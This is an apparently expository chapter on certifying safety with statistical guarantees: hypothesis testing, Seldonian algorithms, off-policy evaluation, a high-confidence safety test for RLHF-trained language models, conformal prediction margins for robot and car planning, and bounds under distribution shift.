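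*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of choice into a set of hypothesis tests. For each setting, the hypothesis is that its risk is above the limit. The developer computes a p-value, which bounds the probability that a setting with too much risk would look at least this good. The developer then applies a correction for multiple testing and certifies the settings whose hypotheses are rejected.

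Suppose the company considers ten thresholds, from 95% down to 50%, and sets δ at 5%. The table shows the results for the first five.

| Threshold | Drops in 1,000 items | p-value | Bonferroni (limit 0.5%) | Fixed sequence (limit 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3 | 0.0003% | Certified | Certified |
| 90% | 6 | 0.02% | Certified | Certified |
| 85% | 8 | 0.2% | Certified | Certified |
| 80% | 11 | 2.0% | Not certified | Certified |
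| 75% | 15 | 15% | Not certified | Testing stops |

With probability at least 95%, every certified threshold meets the limit. The company can therefore use any of them, and can even use the same 1,000 records to find the one that handles the most items. If no threshold passes, the company must do without a guarantee or collect more data.

In this example, lowering the threshold can only add drops, so the natural order is to test from the highest threshold down. The number of drops per item attempted is less predictable, because raising the threshold also reduces the number of attempts. Angelopoulos and colleagues stress that their method still works in such cases, while earlier methods required a single parameter, with risk that moves in only one direction as the parameter increases. If several parameters interact, a developer can use separate data to find a promising order for testing their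 combinations. The developer can also start the sequence at several points and divide δ among them, or use a more general scheme in which each certified combination passes its share of δ on to its neighbours.

The choice of p-value matters as much as the correction. The table uses exact binomial probabilities. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) writes out the same procedure with a p-value from Hoeffding's inequality, which would be 45% here even for a threshold with no drops at all. (The paper also allows a sharper version.)

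### One candidate, one test

Thomas and colleagues built data splitting into the learning algorithm itself. They call an algorithm Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, if it satisfies

P(g(returned policy) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the user defines g so that it is positive for an unacceptable policy. For a chance constraint, g is the policy's failure probability minus ε. The probability in the Seldonian condition is over the data that the algorithm receives, so δ is the certification error.

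A typical Seldonian algorithm works as follows:

1. The user supplies g, δ and a way to estimate g from data.
2. The algorithm splits the data into a training part and a test part. For their first examples, Thomas and colleagues put 20% into training and 80% into testing.
3. Using only the training part, it looks for the best-performing candidate that it expects to pass the test.
4. It computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's g from the test part.
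5. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The third step is deliberately pessimistic because an algorithm that searches for policies with a low estimate of g will tend to find some whose estimate is low by luck, and these would do worse on the test data. In one version, the safety test uses Student's t bound, and a candidate must satisfy the same condition on the training data with twice the margin. This doubling affects only how often candidates pass. The error would stay within δ however the algorithm picked its candidate, as long as it didn't use the test data.

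The proof takes a few lines. Fix the training data, and with it the candidate c. If g(c) ≤ 0, returning c is not an error. If g(c) > 0, the algorithm makes an error only if the upper bound U from the test data is at most zero, and then

U ≤ 0 < g(c),

so the bound has missed the true value. The test data are independent of c, so this happens with probability at most δ. Since this is true for any training data, it is also true on average over them. "No Solution Found" counts as safe by definition.

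That last definition needs care because when an algorithm finds no solution, the user typically keeps the existing policy. Thomas and colleagues recommend the method mainly for cases where such a policy exists, but the test doesn't establish that this policy is safe. This isn't a problem if g compares the new policy with the old one, since keeping the old policy can't make things worse. But if g is an absolute limit, the old policy may break it.

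### What the first experiments found

Thomas and colleagues first experimented with prediction rather than control, using fairness as the constraint. In a simulated hiring problem, the algorithm had to predict applicants' ability while keeping the difference between two groups' average prediction errors within 0.1. Ordinary linear regression had a difference of 0.67, and more data would not have reduced it because the most accurate line has the same difference.

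The researchers set δ to 5% and ran each algorithm 2,000 times at each of several sample sizes. The version with Hoeffding's inequality never returned a line that broke the limit, but it needed about 500,000 applicants to return a line in more than half of its runs. A version with Student's t bound needed about 1,500, and it too broke the limit in fewer than 5% of runs. Thomas and colleagues call such algorithms "quasi-Seldonian" because the t bound is exact only for normally distributed averages. Regression with a penalty for unfairness always returned a line, so with little data it often broke the limit.

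They then predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. On a four-point scale, three standard methods overestimated men relative to women by 0.27 or 0.28 points. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm was set to limit this difference to 0.05 and reduced it to 0.03, but its predictions were slightly less accurate. It returned a solution in all 43,303 runs, but each run left out just one student, so the training sets were almost identical. The experiment therefore shows that the method can work on real data, but gives practically no information about its error rate. The simulated applicants are better evidence for that.

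### Testing a policy on another policy's data

Testing a candidate policy for safety requires data about it, but in medicine or driving, running an untested policy to collect that data may be dangerous. High-confidence off-policy evaluation uses runs of an older policy instead. According to *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018), Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh proposed this approach in 2015 to put a lower bound on a new policy's performance before anyone uses it.

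The method weights each recorded run by its likelihood ratio, as in importance sampling for rare events. Suppose the old delivery robot tosses a fair coin at each junction to decide whether to take the shortcut, and the new one takes it with probability 0.9. Each shortcut taken in a recorded run contributes a ratio of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each junction where the robot skipped it contributes 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weight of the run is the product of these ratios. The other probabilities that affect the run, such as the probability of a scrape, are the same under both policies and cancel out, so the developer doesn't need to know them. But the developer must know how likely the old policy was to choose each action, and the old policy must sometimes take every action that the new one might take.

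Averaging the weights over all runs, with successes counted as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's failure probability. But its variance can be high because the weights multiply at every step. With three junctions, the largest weight is 1.8³, or 5.8. With 20, it is about 127,000, and half of all runs have a weight below 0.00004. Nearly all the information about the new policy then comes from a few high-weight runs, which the data may not contain.

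The new policy's failure probability is at most the old policy's failure probability times the largest weight. To certify with this bound that the new policy's failure probability is at most 1%, with δ = 5%, the developer needs about 1,750 failure-free runs of the old policy with three junctions and about 38 million with 20. If the developer could safely run the new policy itself, 299 failure-free runs would be enough.

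Runs missing from the sample can also make an unsafe policy look safe. If the rare runs with large weights are the ones that fail, a typical sample contains none of them, and the estimated failure probability is close to zero. Estimating the probability of success and putting a lower bound on it is safer, because missing a run with a large weight then makes the policy look worse than it is. The developer can also cap the weights, because this can only lower the estimate.

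Researchers can reduce the variance in several ways, most of which give up some certainty. One is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs. According to the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), this can greatly reduce the variance but introduces a bias, which disappears as the data grow. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) builds approximate confidence intervals from learned models of the environment. These intervals need less data, but an error in the model can carry over into them. The 2015 work calls policies that pass with Student's t bound only "semi-safe", since the bound's assumptions may be false.

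Problems with one decision per run are much easier, because each weight is a single ratio. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) covers such problems and uses an empirical Bernstein inequality to compute lower and upper bounds on a new policy's performance from logged decisions.

Thomas and colleagues designed their diabetes experiment to have the same advantage. A person with type 1 diabetes injects insulin before meals, in an amount that depends on two personal settings. A doctor gives a range for each setting, and the old policy picks a random pair of values from these ranges every day. The algorithm considered 27 smaller regions, each covering a quarter of the area spanned by the two ranges, and had to improve blood sugar control without making dangerously low blood sugar worse. All recorded days within a region have equal weight, so the basic estimate for that region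 is the average of their results. After 180 days, each average covers about 45 days.

The algorithm used a Bonferroni correction instead of splitting its data. It divided a δ of 5% by 28 to cover the 27 candidates and the old policy. In 200 simulated trials, it never chose a region that made low blood sugar worse, so its error rate is at most 1.5% with 95% confidence. With six months of data, it almost always found an improvement. Without the safety test, the same algorithm often made low blood sugar worse when it had little data, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

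The delay was modest. The unconstrained algorithm became safe in 95% of trials after about 75 days, while the quasi-Seldonian one began to return new policies frequently after 100 to 150 days. These results concern one simulated adult and depend partly on an approximate model of the patient that reduced the variance. Without that model, the algorithm sometimes chose a harmful region, though well under 5% of the time.

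### Improving on a baseline

When an existing policy works reasonably well, the developer may want a guarantee that its replacement will be at least as good. Safe policy improvement replaces this baseline only if a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance is above the baseline's performance.

The weights have lower variance when the policy stays close to the baseline. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes a method that trains a new policy and then mixes it with the baseline in different proportions. If the delivery robot follows the new policy 10% of the time and the old one 90% of the time, the ratio for a shortcut is 0.9 + 0.1 × 1.8 = 1.08. Over 20 junctions, the largest weight is then 4.7 instead of 127,000, and about 1,400 failure-free runs are enough to certify a 1% limit. However, the mixture captures only part of the improvement.

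The method returns the mixture with the highest lower bound. This again selects among candidates, so if all the bounds come from the same data, the developer has to divide δ among the mixtures or test the winner on fresh data. The values of δ in comparisons of such methods also need checking. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* notes that some of the values it used for this method, 0.9 and 1, give only 10% confidence and none, respectively.

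A more precise estimator allows larger changes to the policy. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) combines importance sampling with a learned estimate of future rewards, so the weights only correct that estimate's errors. In Mountain Car, a simulation of a car with a weak engine on a hill, this improved the policy much more than importance sampling alone, which couldn't accept policies very different from the old one. But most of the new policies in this test were good, which favours any method that accepts more of them. The paper's bounds are also approximate, since each is the estimated value minus a multiple of its estimated standard error.

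### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian procedure to language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to get high rewards. An existing variant, Safe RLHF, adds a separate cost model, trained on comparisons of harmfulness, and trains the language model to keep the average cost below a limit, but it doesn't test whether the trained model meets that limit.

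HC-RLHF trains a candidate model with a pessimistic limit on cost, which requires the average plus a multiple of the standard deviation to stay below a threshold τ. It then generates the candidate's responses to held-out prompts, scores them with the cost model and uses Student's t-distribution to compute an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound is no higher than τ, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns no solution, and the developer may keep the original model.

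Chittepu and colleagues trained three small models (Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B) with HC-RLHF and compared them with versions trained with Safe RLHF. Among prompts where the cost model rated both responses safe, the HC-RLHF response had the higher reward 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5. This is weak evidence of helpfulness, because the responses were scored with the same reward model that both methods used in training.

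A separate comparison used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini as the judge on 100 new prompts. For helpfulness, the HC-RLHF version of Llama won 55, tied 15 and lost 30. For harmlessness, it won 46, tied 25 and lost 29. If the two versions were equally harmless, a gap at least that large would occur about 6% of the time. The results for Qwen2.5 were similar, with 57 wins for helpfulness and 49 for harmlessness. These comparisons suggest the pessimistic limit didn't make the models less helpful, but they don't test the guarantee.

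Two other experiments address the guarantee more directly. In the first, Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama with thresholds of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. They then measured the average cost on a large separate set. HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They did only one run per threshold, and they acknowledge that a single trial can't establish a failure rate.

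In the second experiment, the smallest model was trained 30 times on 1,000 data points, with τ = 0 and δ = 10%. None of the 30 returned models was unsafe. If the runs had been independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate would be 9.5%, barely below the 10% target. They weren't fully independent, because the datasets were bootstrap resamples drawn from the same original data.

Every candidate in those 30 runs also passed the safety test. None was unsafe, so the runs don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model. They are evidence that the training method produces models with low average cost, at least at this threshold. To check the test itself, the researchers would need to run it on many models whose average cost is slightly above the threshold and count how often it approves them.

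### What the language-model test certifies

HC-RLHF has the same proof as other Seldonian algorithms, so the strength of its guarantee depends on the choice of g and on the upper bound. Here g is the average cost minus τ, and limiting an average still allows rare but severe harm.

The costs also have no natural zero. The cost model learns only which of two responses to the same prompt is more harmful, so adding the same number to both costs doesn't change how well it fits the comparisons. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out. Their threshold of zero may therefore not separate harmful responses from harmless ones, and a certificate at that threshold is hard to interpret without checking the scores against human judgments.

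The same procedure would work with a chance constraint. If people labelled each held-out response as harmful or not, the developer could set g to the probability of a harmful response minus ε and use the exact binomial bound. With 4,000 prompts and δ = 10%, a model would pass a 1% limit if at most 31 responses were harmful. Labelling would take more human labour than using a learned cost model, and the guarantee would still depend on the labels being right.

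Assuming approximate normality is less of a concern with 4,000 prompts, unless a few extreme costs dominate the average. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version that uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires known limits on the cost but doesn't assume a particular distribution. Both versions assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test. The researchers note that this could fail if users rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection, or if such requests become more common.

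### Trying again after a failed test

A developer whose policy fails the test will usually want to change it and try again. Each new attempt gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass. If every test uses fresh data and an unsafe policy has at most a δ = 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe policies passes is up to about 40%.

Reusing the test data weakens the guarantee by an amount that depends on how much the developer learns from each failure. If the developer learns only that a candidate failed, later candidates can depend on that fact but on nothing else about the test data. The sequence of candidates that the developer would try after repeated failures is therefore effectively fixed in advance. By Boole's inequality, the probability of approving an unsafe model within k attempts is at most kδ, or 50% for ten attempts with δ = 5%.

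More detailed feedback can make δ meaningless. Suppose a language model gives harmful responses to 3% of prompts, including about nine of the 299 test prompts. A developer who sees these nine can add a rule to refuse exactly those prompts. The model then passes the test with no failures, but it still responds harmfully to about 3% of new prompts. Developers can cause the same problem unintentionally by reading the failures and adjusting the training until similar cases disappear.

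A developer can plan for retries by dividing δ among them. If ten attempts are allowed and the developer learns only whether each one passed or failed, each can have a δ of 0.5%. Each test then needs 528 failure-free trials instead of 299. If the number of attempts is unlimited, the developer can spend half of δ on the first, a quarter on the second and so on, since these shares never add up to more than δ. The tenth attempt then needs 988 failure-free trials. Developers who want to study the failures in detail need new test data for the next attempt, and still have to divide δ.

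The general remedies that Thomas and colleagues propose also apply to repeated tests on the same data, which they do not discuss. They keep test data separate from training data, divide δ when testing several candidates, and fall back on the existing policy when none passes. When a developer has too little data for a guarantee, they suggest using approximate bounds rather than an ordinary algorithm without a guarantee. These bounds need far less data and still give the user a rough idea of the risk.

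## How does conformal prediction turn forecast errors into safety margins?

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to measure how wrong a forecast is likely to be, so a planner can keep that much extra distance. The forecast can come from any model, including a neural network, because the method needs only the forecast's errors.

Suppose a car forecasts a pedestrian's path for the next 20 time steps and must stay at least one metre away throughout. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) uses a similar example. In the simplest version, the pedestrian walks the same way whatever the car does.

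### From forecast errors to a margin

In split conformal prediction, the designer trains the forecaster on one set of recorded paths and keeps a second set for calibration. For each calibration path, the designer measures the distance between the forecast and actual positions at each of the 20 steps. The largest distance is the path's score.

With N calibration paths, the designer sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

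⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 paths and ε = 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.8 m, the car plans to stay at least 1.8 m from the forecast position at every step.

With too few calibration paths, conformal prediction gives an infinite margin. At ε = 5%, the margin for 18 paths would have to be the 19th smallest of 18 errors, which doesn't exist. The designer needs at least 19 paths, and with exactly 19 the margin is the largest error among them. The minimum grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, to 99 paths for a 1% limit and 999 for 0.1%.

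Each 20-step path supplies only one score because errors within a path aren't exchangeable, while scores from separately recorded paths can be.

### Why the method works

A new path's score and the 99 calibration scores make 100 scores in total. If these are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest calibration score exactly when at least 95 calibration scores are below it, which means its rank is 96 or higher. This happens with probability 5/100, so the margin covers the new path's largest error with probability 95/100. Ties can only raise this coverage probability.

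The same argument gives a probability of at least 1 − ε for any N. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the probability is also at most 1 − ε + 1/(N + 1), as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. The margin is therefore barely larger than needed to cover the scores.

The guarantee holds regardless of the shape of the error distribution or the quality of the forecaster, although a poor forecaster leads to a larger margin. The designer must not train the forecaster on the calibration paths, because a network usually fits its training data better than new data, and the margin would then be too small. The new path must also come from the same distribution as the calibration paths. Weighted, robust and adaptive versions of the method relax this condition.

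### From a covered path to a safe plan

The margin puts a circle of radius 0.8 m around the forecast position at each step, and together these circles form a tube. If the pedestrian's actual path stays inside the tube, the plan is safe. At each step, the car is at least 1.8 m from the forecast position and the pedestrian is at most 0.8 m from it, so by the triangle inequality they are at least 1 m apart.

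Since the path stays inside the tube at all 20 steps with probability at least 95%, the plan meets a joint chance constraint with ε = 5%. The same reasoning works for other safety requirements. If a safety score changes by at most L per metre the pedestrian moves, the planner adds a margin of L × 0.8 to the score.

The planner can compare any number of plans without weakening the guarantee. When the path is inside the tube, every plan that keeps the required distance from the forecast is safe, so an optimiser can't select an unsafe plan that looks safe by chance.

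The actual risk of the car coming too close to a pedestrian is usually well below ε, because a pedestrian who leaves the tube may walk away from the car, and many plans never come near the edge of the tube.

### Planning again at every step

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built this idea into model predictive control in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*. Their controller makes a new forecast and plan after every step, so a margin calibrated only on the initial forecasts doesn't cover the errors of later ones.

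They therefore calculate a separate margin for each combination of when the car makes a forecast and which time step it forecasts. For a run of T steps, each margin has a failure probability of ε/T, and Boole's inequality limits the total failure probability to ε. If the car follows its first plan to the end, the guarantee depends on the T forecasts made at the start. If it replans at every step, it carries out only the first step of each plan, so its safety depends on T one-step-ahead forecasts. The margins for later steps only make the next plan more likely to be feasible.

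Replanning doesn't reset the permitted risk, as it did for the car on the two curves, because ε covers all the one-step forecasts together.

In a simulation of a mobile robot among three pedestrians, Lindemann and colleagues used 2,000 calibration trajectories, 20 time steps and ε = 5%. Dividing ε equally among the steps gave each a limit of 0.25%, so each margin was the fifth-largest calibration error for that step. In 498 of 500 test trajectories (99.6%), the errors of the forecasts made at the start stayed within all 20 margins. The target was 95%, so the margins were larger than necessary. Replanning reduced the average cost of the robot's route from 414 to 367, because new forecasts are more accurate than old ones.

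Dividing ε among the steps also takes more data. Finite margins for 20 steps require at least 399 trajectories, compared with 19 for a single score based on the largest error. But the single score gives every step the same margin. If forecasts are typically off by 0.1 m at the first step and 2 m at the last, the largest error nearly always comes from the end of the path, and the car might have to keep a 3 m margin even at the first step.

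Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) solve this problem in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* by weighting the error at each step before taking the largest. In the example, the designer could divide each error by its typical size. If the 95th smallest score is then 1.6, the margin is 0.16 m at the first step and 3.2 m at the last. Cleaveland and colleagues use one part of the calibration data to find the weights that give the smallest threshold, and the rest to compute the margin. Badly chosen weights make some margins larger than necessary but don't affect the guarantee.

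The same approach can cover replanning. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) divides each error by a constant and takes the largest result over all planning times, forecast steps and agents. One threshold then covers every forecast the controller uses during a run.

### Average coverage and coverage for one calibration set

The basic guarantee is marginal, meaning that the 95% is an average over both the new path and the calibration data. If many companies each recorded 99 paths, computed a margin and tested it on one new pedestrian, about 95% of those pedestrians would stay inside their tubes.

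A single company usually calibrates once and then uses the same margin on every trip, so making more trips won't correct a margin that is too small. The margin's coverage depends on which 99 paths the company recorded. Cleaveland and colleagues note that this coverage follows a beta distribution. For 99 paths and ε = 5%, the mean is 95% and the standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points. The company has a 44% chance of getting a margin that covers less than 95% of new paths, and a 2.5% chance of getting one that covers less than 90%.

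A calibration-conditional guarantee limits the chance of such an unlucky margin to δ. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues obtain one by replacing ε with the smaller value

ε − √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

which allows for sampling error through Hoeffding's inequality, and using the score in position N × (1 − this value), rounded up. The corrected value has to be positive. With ε and δ both at 5%, this requires at least 600 paths.

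The exact rule needs only 59 paths. As in the scenario approach's wall example, the probability that the largest of N scores is too small a margin is at most 0.95ᴺ, which is 4.8% for 59 paths. With more paths, the designer can ignore some of the largest scores and use the binomial formula to keep δ within its limit.

The table shows which score each rule uses as the margin when ε = 5% and, for the last two columns, δ = 5%.

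| Calibration paths | Marginal | Conditional, exact | Conditional, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19th smallest (the largest) | None | None |
| 59 | 57th | 59th (the largest) | None |
| 99 | 95th | 98th | None |
| 600 | 571st | 580th | 600th (the largest) |

With 600 paths, the exact rule is only slightly more cautious than the marginal one, while Hoeffding's correction still uses the largest error in the data. If the scores are independent draws from one distribution, a designer who wants a conditional guarantee has little reason to use Hoeffding's correction.

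### When no plan is feasible

A large margin can leave the car without a safe route. Suppose two pedestrians are 3 m apart and the car, treated as a point, must stay 1 m from each. If their positions were known exactly, the car would need a 2 m gap and could pass between them. Adding a 0.8 m margin for each pedestrian raises the required gap to 3.6 m, so the car can't pass. In a crowd, the margins may block every route and force the car to stop.

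The replanning guarantee of Lindemann and colleagues assumes that the controller finds a feasible plan at every step. If it sometimes doesn't, the proof still shows that the probability of an unsafe run is at most ε plus the probability that planning fails at some step. This is because a run can be unsafe only if a forecast error exceeds its margin or the controller fails to find a plan. The calibration data for the forecasts don't limit the probability that planning fails.

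Lindemann and colleagues tested their planner in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car had to cross an intersection with four pedestrians in a run of 30 seconds, or 60 planning steps. The margins grew too large to plan the entire run from the start, so the car replanned every half second and looked only five seconds ahead. The planner's model of the car's motion differed from the simulator's. The planner could also violate the margin at a penalty, so that it could always return a command.

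They made two other compromises. Because they had only 1,500 calibration trajectories, they divided ε = 5% by 30 instead of 60, which raises Boole's bound on the failure probability for the full run to 10%. They also used the smallest margin found at any planning time for each number of steps ahead, since the margins were similar. The car broke the safety limit in one of 100 test runs. Its failure probability is therefore at most 4.7% with 95% confidence, by the exact binomial bound. This is direct evidence that the controller met the 5% target in the simulator, but the theorem doesn't strictly apply to the version they tested.

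Another option is to switch to a backup controller when the main planner is unreliable. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) combines conformal prediction with a safe fallback. The guarantee depends on the fallback being safe wherever the robot might need it. Braking may be enough for a slow delivery robot, but not for a car that would stop on a railway crossing.

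### Control from camera images

A planner that uses only camera images may have no list of positions to forecast. This is common for objects such as ropes, whose shape is hard to describe with a few measurements. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to this problem.

In their system, a neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. The list has five numbers for the simplest task and 12 for the other two tasks with safety constraints. The system adds the change since the previous image, so the state also reflects motion. Another network, the world model, predicts the next state from the current state and the robot's action.

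The forecast error e is a list of numbers, and errors are usually larger in some directions than in others. Nath and colleagues use the score eᵀΣ⁻¹e, where Σ is an estimate of the errors' covariance. The score is the squared length of the error after adjusting for its usual size in each direction. Conformal prediction then chooses a threshold that the score exceeds with probability at most ε/T at each of the T steps in a plan. The errors whose scores fall below the threshold form an ellipsoid.

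The planner chooses a sequence of actions and feedback that corrects deviations from the plan. It also computes a tube of the latent states that could result from errors inside the ellipsoids. The whole tube must satisfy the safety constraint and stay in a region that contains about 90% of the calibration states, so that the robot doesn't rely on the world model where data is scarce. Because the safety constraint concerns the physical world, another network classifies latent states as safe or unsafe. Nath and colleagues calibrate this network's threshold separately, on held-out images of unsafe states.

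The system ran in simulation on three tasks, with 35 pairs of start and goal positions for each. A two-joint arm had to avoid a range of joint angles, a robot had to carry a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope over a bump. The system was safe in all joint-angle and rope runs and in 94% of cube runs. Without the error margins, the same planner was also safe in all joint-angle runs, but in only 25% to 31% of cube runs and 69% to 78% of rope runs. The margins reduced how often the rope reached its goal from 92% to 89%. Planning took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step.

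These results suggest that accounting for errors in the world model helps considerably on two of the tasks, but they don't establish a low failure rate. At 95% confidence, the failure probability could still be as high as 8.2% after 35 runs without a violation, and as high as 17% for the cube, which had two violations. On real robot arms, the paper tested only the planner without safety constraints.

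The theorem also guarantees much less than safe completion of the robot's task. It covers only whether the latent states stay inside the tube during one plan of five or ten steps, while the recorded runs for the arm and the cube last up to 100 steps. It doesn't cover mistakes by the network that checks safety. Calibration limits how often that network accepts a typical unsafe image, but the planner searches for states that the network accepts and may find unsafe ones among them. The tube comes from a linear approximation of the world model, and the theorem has no separate allowance for the error in that approximation.

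The calibration levels are loose as well. The failure level in the appendix is 10% for the joint angles and the cube, and 40% for the rope. Even if these figures apply to a whole plan instead of each step, the rope could leave its tube in up to 40% of plans. The 35 safe rope runs are therefore better evidence of how cautious the planner was than of the certified level.

The theorem also assumes that forecast errors in operation are exchangeable with the calibration errors. The main text describes the calibration data as held out, but according to the appendix they come from the same expert runs that trained the models. If calibration includes transitions used in training, the calibration errors may be unusually small. The dataset for the joint-angle task contains 200,000 transitions, but those from the same run are related, so they carry less information than independent ones would. The planner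 may also choose different actions from the expert's.

### Coverage in each situation

Nath and colleagues set out to find an error set that contains the error with probability 1 − ε at each state and action. Standard conformal calibration guarantees this only on average over states and actions, so coverage can be much lower for some state-action pairs.

The coverage guarantee also averages over pedestrians. Suppose 90% of recorded paths come from people walking and 10% from children running. A margin that covers every walking pedestrian and half of the running children has 95% coverage overall. Near a school, half of the running children may still move outside the margin. A calibration-conditional guarantee doesn't prevent this, because it conditions only on the calibration data and still averages over pedestrians.

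Scaling the margin by an estimate of the forecast's uncertainty can help. If the estimate is higher for running children than for walking adults, the children get wider tubes and the adults get narrower ones. The guarantee still holds only on average, and the children's tubes may still be too narrow if the estimate is wrong.

The designer can guarantee coverage for each group by calibrating on each separately, provided the car can tell which group a pedestrian belongs to before it plans. At ε = 5%, every group needs at least 19 paths for a marginal guarantee and 59 for a conditional one with δ = 5%. If running children make up one in 200 recorded paths, collecting 19 of them takes about 3,800 recordings on average. Dividing the groups further, by weather or time of day, leaves fewer paths in each. If the designer treats every exact combination of speed, distance and surroundings as its own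 group, most groups will have no calibration paths, and the method can give those groups only an infinite margin.

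## What remains of the guarantee when the environment changes?

The margins in the last section assume that new pedestrians behave like the recorded ones. But traffic may get heavier after calibration, the weather may worsen, or the designer may have calibrated in a simulator. Users of a language model may discover a new way to word harmful requests. The policy causes none of these changes, so its designer can't work out their size from the policy. The size of a shift that a new policy causes is easier to work out because, as Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Conformal Policy Control*, the designer knows exactly how that policy chooses its actions.

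### Two bounds on the new failure probability

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Failure is an event, so if the distance between testing and operation is t, then

P(failure in operation) ≤ P(failure in testing) + t ≤ ε + t.

A policy certified at 0.1% may therefore fail on 1.1% of runs when t is 1%. Suppose a language model gives harmful responses to 0.1% of test prompts, and then a new attack that always works spreads online and makes up 1% of prompts. The model now responds harmfully to about 1.1% of prompts. This example shows that the bound can't be much lower.

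The second bound uses likelihood ratios. The failure probability in operation is the sum, over all failed outcomes, of each outcome's probability in testing times its likelihood ratio. If no ratio is above B, then

P(failure in operation) ≤ B × P(failure in testing) ≤ Bε.

If the likelihood ratio is at most B = 2, a certified failure probability of 0.1% rises to at most 0.2%. This holds even when the total variation distance t is large. For example, if half of the test conditions disappear and the other half become twice as common, t is 50% but no likelihood ratio exceeds 2. For the new attack, t is only 1%, but the likelihood ratio is infinite because the attack never occurred in testing.

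For the car that drove 10% of its test trips on wet roads and 40% in operation, t is 30% and the largest ratio is 4. Its failure probability in testing is 0.59%. Adding t bounds the failure probability in operation at 30.6%, and multiplying by the ratio bounds it at 2.4%. The true value is 2.06%. If the certificate for the test conditions is wrong with probability at most δ, so is the certificate converted with either bound.

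### Why guarantees for rare failures break first

A t of 1% makes little difference to a policy with a 20% limit, but it is ten times as large as a 0.1% limit. To preserve a limit of one in a million, t must be around one in a million too. Checking during operation that t is this small is as hard as certifying the policy in the new environment. A new condition that affects 1% of runs has a 95% chance of appearing within 299 runs, but one that affects one run in a million needs about three million runs to have the same chance.

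Gradual changes also affect rare failures proportionally more. When the standard deviation of the robot's position error grows from 0.10 m to 0.12 m, the robot's failure probability rises from 1% to 2.6% with a 0.23 m margin, but from about one in a million to 32 in a million with a 0.48 m margin. The likelihood ratio of the new error distribution to the old one is about 1.9 at 0.23 m and 28 at 0.48 m, and it grows without limit for larger errors. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 8.8%, so the first bound is valid for both margins but too loose to be useful at 0.48 m.

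### Reweighting for a known change

When the designer knows the likelihood ratios, conformal prediction can use them to correct its margin, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) showed. Covariate shift means the inputs change in frequency, while the distribution of outcomes for any given input stays the same. For example, the car may meet more running children on a route past a school, but they run the same way as before.

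Suppose 10% of 200 calibration paths come from running children and the rest from adults, and the children's share rises to 30% in operation. Each child's path then gets a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and each adult's path gets 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.78. The calculation includes the new path with an infinite error and picks the smallest margin that leaves at most a fraction ε of the total weight outside it.

If the new pedestrian is a child, the total weight is 203, and 5% of that is 10.15. The new path accounts for 3 of the 10.15, which leaves room for two more children outside the margin. So if the children have the largest errors, the margin is the third-largest error. Ordinary conformal prediction would use the tenth-largest, leaving nine of the 20 children outside the margin.

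The weights need to be correct only up to a common factor, which cancels. The designer can estimate them from recordings of the conditions in operation, without recording how each pedestrian then moved. But the exact guarantee holds only for the true weights, so estimation errors can reduce coverage.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90.2% of test points without a shift, but only 82.2% after the researchers made some kinds of measurement more common. With the true weights, average coverage rose to 90.8%, but it varied more from split to split because much of the information came from a few heavily weighted points. A common estimate of the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared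 weights, is about 138 for the 200 paths.

*KMM-CP* (2026) gives two conditions for the guarantee. The outcome must have the same distribution as before for any given input, and any input that occurs in operation must also have been possible in calibration. Fog breaks the first condition if it makes people walk differently and the car's inputs don't include visibility. It breaks the second if the calibration data contain no fog. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) covers a related correction for label shift, where the frequency of each outcome changes but the distribution of inputs for that outcome does not.

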